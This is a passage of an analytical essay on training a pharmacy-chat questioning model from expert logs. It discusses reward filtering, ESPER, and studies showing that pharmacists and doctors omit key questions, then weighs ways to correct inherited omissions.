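With two options, the filter therefore multiplies the odds of asking by the ratio of the two success rates. In the example, it turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. A more realistic difference in success rates has much less effect. If 25% of pharmacists ask and the rest stop, asking would have to succeed more than three times as often as stopping for most of the remaining records to include the question. The filter also counts all failures equally, so a death would carry no more weight than a mild rash.

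Asking for the highest score can be worse still. In another of the paper's examples, one action always earns slightly less than the maximum, say 0.99, and another earns 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Only the second action can earn 1, so a model asked for a score of 1 will always choose it, even though its average score will be 0.01.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that the method works when luck plays almost no part. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that any step departs from its usual result, $\alpha$ the minimum share of records that reach the requested score, and $H$ the number of steps. If the requested score also falls by whatever reward the model has already earned, the average result falls short of the request by at most

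$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

With no randomness, $\epsilon$ and the shortfall are both zero. For a four-step task with an $\epsilon$ of 1% and an $\alpha$ of one half, the limit on the shortfall is already 0.64 out of a maximum score of 4. Customers' answers are far less predictable than an $\epsilon$ of 1% implies.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the same kind of method on games of chance. In the simplest, one action always earned 1, and another earned 1 half the time but averaged −2.5 because its losses were large. Copying only the attempts that earned 1 meant choosing the gamble a third of the time, for an average of

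$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

More data wouldn't help, because the filter removes every example of the gamble going wrong.

The ESPER method separates the agent's choices from its luck. It groups attempts by what the agent did and keeps clues about how the environment happened to respond out of the groups. It then labels each attempt with its group's average score, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. The best possible average score was 1 in each game.

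| Game | Aiming for a high score | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The filter could also make long conversations look easier than they are. Suppose 5% of customers leave after each question. A pharmacist who asks eight questions would lose about a third of his customers, but the log of successful chats would contain only those who stayed. A model trained on that log would have no examples of customers leaving, which could push it towards asking too many questions. Chats in which the pharmacist skipped a question and got lucky have the opposite effect.

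ESPER's approach needs the failures as well as the successes. A pharmacy could keep its unsuccessful chats and compare how customers fared after pharmacists asked about other medicines and after they didn't. Someone would have to collect what happened to customers afterwards, since it isn't in the chat log. The pharmacists' unrecorded reasons for asking could also distort the comparison. If they ask mainly when a customer seems ill, the customers they ask will tend to do worse, and a useful question will look harmful. The pharmacy could avoid this by prompting pharmacists to ask in a random half of chats.

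## Copying experts' habits and omissions

A pharmacist can have all the information he needs and still leave out a useful question because he is in a hurry, follows a routine or earns money from sales. *Grounded in Reality* acknowledges that its model inherits experts' biases, such as a preference for brevity. The pharmacists tended to finish their questions in three to five turns. The paper also acknowledges that experts may omit a critical safety question, such as one about allergies. It doesn't count such omissions in Alibaba's logs, but researchers who counted them in other pharmacies found them very common.

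### Counting the questions that staff ask

Researchers usually study which questions pharmacy staff ask by sending in an actor with a fixed story and noting the questions. Kunow and Langer (2025), in *Simulated patient methodology for the investigation of community pharmacy practice*, report that researchers have used this method in at least 52 countries and now consider it the gold standard.

In 2018, Loh, Lee and colleagues sent an actor to 100 pharmacies in and around Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, to ask for something for a cough (*Practice of pharmaceutical care by community pharmacists in response to self-medication request*, 2023). In the scenario, the patient was the actor's father, a 60-year-old taxi driver who smoked and had diabetes and high blood pressure. He was taking perindopril, a blood-pressure medicine that can cause a dry cough and might have caused his. The actor gave these details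 only if the pharmacist asked.

The researchers listed ten questions that a pharmacist should ask. Nobody asked all ten, and the median was two. Almost everyone asked whether the cough was dry, but only 13 asked about other medicines and only 9 recognised that a medicine might be the cause. Of the 98 pharmacists who recommended a treatment, 31 recommended one that was unsuitable given the father's conditions and his work as a driver.

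Shi, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Dispensing Antibiotics without a Prescription for Acute Cough Associated with Common Cold*, used a case closer to the cough example in *Grounded in Reality*. In 2018, their actor made 147 visits to pharmacies in Shenyang, China, on behalf of a child or an adult with a cold and a cough. These are the shares of visits in which staff asked each question.

| Topic | Malaysia | Shenyang, child | Shenyang, adult |
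|---|---|---|---|
| Phlegm | 97% | 74% | 80% |
| Allergies | 8% | 40% | 31% |
| Treatment already tried | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| Medical history | 25% | 3% | 4% |

In Shenyang, staff asked about the colour of the phlegm in only 10% of visits, although it is one of the three targets in the Learn-to-Ask example. Shi and colleagues didn't distinguish licensed pharmacists from assistants, so the pharmacists may have done better than the staff as a whole.

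Reviews covering more countries also find problems. *Performance of retail pharmacies in low- and middle-income Asian settings* covers 43 studies from 14 countries and reports shortcomings. *A review of the provision of appropriate advice by pharmacy staff* found that the share of staff in developing countries who gave appropriate advice ranged from 0% to 96%, and that only a minority did so in 83% of the scenarios. Wealthier countries have similar problems. *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies* found "considerable deficits" in German pharmacies' advice.

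Text consultations with doctors are more like Alibaba's service than a visit to a shop. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2024) analysed 321 of them in China, in which actors described hives or a child's diarrhoea. The median doctor on public platforms covered 17% of the questions in national guidelines, compared with 29% on a private platform. The median number of replies was four on the public platforms and five on the private one, similar to the length of conversations in Alibaba's log.

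Short consultations can still be good ones. *Investigating the relationship between consultation length and quality of tele-dermatology E-consults* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors covered only 11% of a 23-item guideline for hives, yet 84% made the right diagnosis. About three quarters asked for a photograph of the rash, which may have made many of the other questions unnecessary. But only 24% prescribed appropriately, so a trainer who kept every consultation with a correct diagnosis would also keep most of the bad prescriptions.

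A trainer who judged success from the transcript alone would also have trouble spotting harmful omissions. If a pharmacist never asks about other medicines, the transcript won't mention the father's perindopril. The cough syrup will then look like a sensible recommendation, because the transcript contains no evidence that the question mattered.

None of these rates comes from Alibaba's pharmacists, who may ask more. But a conversation of three to five turns, with one question per turn, cannot include ten questions.

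### Hurry, habit and pay

The Malaysian results suggest that pharmacists' omissions come from habit more than time pressure. In 74 of the 100 pharmacies, there were no other customers during the visit, yet 63 of the pharmacists spent a minute or less on the consultation, so at least 37 were that quick with nobody else waiting. Records from quiet days would therefore contain much the same omissions, which makes them a less promising way for a trainer to learn what pharmacists value.

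Sometimes the platform forces doctors to be brief. Gong and colleagues found that 10 of 13 online hospital platforms limited the interaction between doctor and patient, including one that allowed three replies and a maximum of 300 words. In a log from that platform, a doctor may have stopped because he had learned enough or because he had reached the limit. Learn-to-Ask would label both endings STOP, and the model would still stop at the limit on a platform that had none.

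Pay could affect which questions experts ask as well as how many. In Shenyang, staff sold antibiotics without a prescription in 88% of visits, usually after the actor requested them. Such sales are illegal, and antibiotics don't shorten a cold. Staff asked in only 2 of the 147 visits whether the customer already had cold medicine at home. Someone who profits from a sale has little reason to ask that. But the study didn't examine how the staff were paid, so habit or customers' expectations may explain the omission just as well.

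Payment can also encourage questions. On the private platform that Song and colleagues studied, doctors kept the whole consultation fee, and the median price was 42 yuan, compared with 10 on public platforms. The private doctors covered more of the guidelines and were more often right about the diagnosis. But they also faced public reviews, and the doctors who chose to work there may have differed from the others, so the fee may not explain all of the difference. Trainers therefore need to know how a platform pays its experts before treating their questions as a measure of what customers need.

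### Professionals' decisions as labels

The same problem arises whenever a model learns from professionals' decisions. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients doctors will test for a heart attack. The records reflect which patients were ill, but also who could get to the hospital, what doctors usually look for and which tests bring in money. A model that predicts the decisions accurately will have learned all of these influences together. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that imperfectly measured health data can cause algorithms to "reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgment".

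*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the mismatch as predicting one thing while hoping for another. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnosis the radiologist makes in the moment, but its designers hope for the judgement she would reach on reflection. Similarly, a target set contains what a pharmacist found out during one chat, which may be less than he would want to know if he reread the chat the next day.

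Learn-to-Ask could magnify an omission through its reward for stopping. In a hypothetical log of 100 chats like the Malaysian visits, an opening question about the type of cough would average 3.94 out of 4 before any half credit, and one about other medicines would average 2.26. Since the median pharmacist asked two questions, the model would probably learn to stop after about two and would rarely ask about other medicines. It might never ask that question, which the pharmacists asked in 13% of visits. This effect is calculated from the reward, not measured. Real customers would also weaken it by mentioning their tablets unprompted, since the extractor could then add them to the target set.

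Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, measured errors in the decision to test for a heart attack, using 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital. They trained an algorithm on two thirds of the data to predict what a test would find. They then used it to identify groups of patients in the remaining third whom doctors might have misjudged, and checked what had happened to those patients rather than assuming that the algorithm was right when doctors disagreed with it.

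Doctors tested many patients who didn't need it and failed to test many who did. The researchers estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, and over the next month these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which clinical guidelines recommend testing. About a third of those problems were fatal.

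A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the decisions alone can't reveal these mistakes. Suppose the test is always accurate. Let $b$ be the patient's true chance of having a blocked artery and $h$ the doctor's estimate of it. Let $c$ be the cost of the test, $G$ the benefit of treating a blockage after subtracting the cost of treatment, and $\nu$ whatever the doctor personally gains by ordering the test. Then

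$$\text{testing is worthwhile if } b > \frac{c}{G} \qquad \text{the doctor tests if } h > \frac{c - \nu}{G}$$

If $c/G$ is 5% and the personal gain lowers the doctor's threshold to 3%, a patient with a 4% risk gets an unnecessary test. Another patient has a 10% risk, but the doctor puts it at 2% and sends her home. Payment for tests can explain the first mistake but not the second, which requires misjudging the risk. For a pharmacist, each extra question may take unpaid time, which makes $\nu$ negative. Pay alone could then explain why he leaves questions out, even if he judges every risk correctly.

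The hospital's doctors made systematic errors of judgement. They chose whom to test as though they used a much simpler model of risk than the one that best predicted the results, and they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained on more data from the same doctors would learn these errors more thoroughly.

To check whether testing would have helped, the researchers compared shifts. Patients arrive without knowing which staff are on duty, and some staff test more than others. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no statistically significant difference to health. But high-risk patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were 32% (2.5 percentage points) less likely to die in the following year. Similarly, a pharmacy model might do a great deal of good by asking the right customers about their tablets, even if asking everyone more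 questions would do little.

### What an average of many experts can correct

Learning from many experts does remove some mistakes. Three of the Malaysian pharmacists recommended a medicine without asking anything, while others asked up to eight questions. A model trained on all of them would reliably ask whether the cough was dry, at any time of day, and would spare customers the worst consultations.

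Suppose each expert misjudges the value of a question by a shared error $B$ plus an individual error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ experts is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $B$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 3, the expected squared error is 10 for a single expert and 1.09 for the average of a hundred experts. The average is much more accurate than a typical expert, but almost all of its remaining error comes from $B$, which every expert shares, so adding a thousand more experts would hardly help.

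Disagreeing with experts is risky too, because they may have information the model lacks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had heart tracings for some patients but left them out of the main algorithm. When they added the tracings, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including every untested patient in the highest-risk group. The doctors had seen reassuring evidence that the algorithm lacked. The outcomes still showed that doctors were missing high-risk patients, but simply trusting the algorithm over the doctors would have exaggerated the problem. For a pharmacy model, adding questions is less risky than leaving out ones the pharmacists asked, since most unnecessary questions only waste time. Omissions therefore need much stronger evidence.

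### Requiring the missing questions

*Grounded in Reality* reports no test of its proposed penalty for skipping a critical safety question, and GRPO could cancel out a small penalty. Changing the stop label would be more reliable. If nobody has mentioned allergies by the time the pharmacist stops, the trainer could label that turn CONTINUE and make allergies its only target. Asking about them would then earn 4 and stopping would earn 0. But at the Malaysian rate, 92 of every 100 chats would no longer contain a turn where stopping was correct, and the model might learn never to stop asking. The trainer could end each of these chats with an invented exchange in which the customer reports having no allergies, and label the next turn STOP. The main drawback is that every customer has to answer the question, so someone has to decide which risks justify asking it.

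Clinical guidelines could supply many more targets, including questions that none of the pharmacists asked. Song and colleagues recommend that platforms give doctors templates based on guidelines, but their study didn't test any. Alibaba's researchers also don't report any effect from adding safety guidelines to the grader's prompt.

But a long list would weaken the reward. If all 23 items in the guideline for hives were targets, almost any sensible opening question would match one. Every question in a GRPO group might earn 4, and the model would then learn nothing about which to ask first. If the conversation also had to continue until the list was empty, a customer with an itchy rash would face more than twenty questions. Clinicians would need to rank the items and mark the few that the model must cover before stopping. They would also need separate lists for symptoms, because a guideline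 for hives can't be used until someone suspects hives.

### Asking more experts

Alibaba's log normally contains one pharmacist's questions for each customer. A trainer could show the same chat to several pharmacists and ask what else they would want to know before recommending a medicine. The customer wouldn't have to answer, because the grader only needs the topics of the pharmacists' questions. The pharmacists would also have time to think, so their labels would be closer to the reflective judgement that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

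How the trainer combines the answers matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 13% chance of thinking of other medicines, the rate in Malaysia. The chance that at least one of five reviewers mentions them is

$$1 - 0.87^5 \approx 0.50$$

while the chance that at least three do is about 2%. Keeping every suggestion would therefore raise the question's chance of reaching the target set from 13% to 50%, but a majority vote would nearly eliminate it. Keeping everything would also admit each reviewer's pointless questions, so someone would have to check the rarer suggestions. The cost is five experts' time for every chat, though a trainer could start with the most common complaints. The Learn-to-Ask experiments didn't include such a comparison.

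*Grounded in Reality* also suggests, only as a future direction, letting experts overrule the model during live conversations. The model would propose a question, and if the expert asked a different one, the system would learn from that choice and from what followed. This would provide the corrections that a stored log lacks, but an expert would have to supervise each chat.

Overruling the model works best for mistakes that the expert notices. An expert can easily reject an odd question about pigeons but overlook the absence of one about perindopril. If the model proposed stopping and its supervisors thought like the Malaysian pharmacists, about 87% of them would not add a question about medicines. A hurried supervisor could even make the model worse by repeatedly cancelling its allergy question. The system could reduce this danger by letting experts add questions freely but asking for a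 reason when they remove a safety question.

### Judging questions by what happened afterwards

Patients' outcomes can reveal an omission that all the experts share. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, describes identifying a heart attack as partly a question of which variable an AI system predicts. For a pharmacy, that variable could be the customer's health a few days later instead of whether she bought something.

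Researchers could use outcomes without changing how anyone works, by making a comparison like the one between hospital shifts. If a chat service sends each customer to whichever pharmacist is free, some customers will happen to get one who usually asks about other medicines. Researchers could compare how those customers and the rest fare, as long as the service doesn't direct difficult cases to particular pharmacists. The pharmacists might also differ in other ways, such as how well they choose medicines, so a randomised comparison would still be clearer.

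Detecting a change in rare harms would require following up many customers. If asking about other medicines halved the rate of serious reactions from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A service with thousands of daily users could reach that number quickly if it followed up its customers.

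Mullainathan and Obermeyer used outcomes to evaluate doctors' decisions, not to train a model to ask questions. Rewarding every question in a chat for the customer's recovery would bring back the credit assignment problem. It would be more practical to use outcomes to test a few topics that experts often omit, then expand the target sets to include the topics that prevent harm. Learn-to-Ask could still provide a reward at every turn, and the outcomes would help decide which topics the target sets include.
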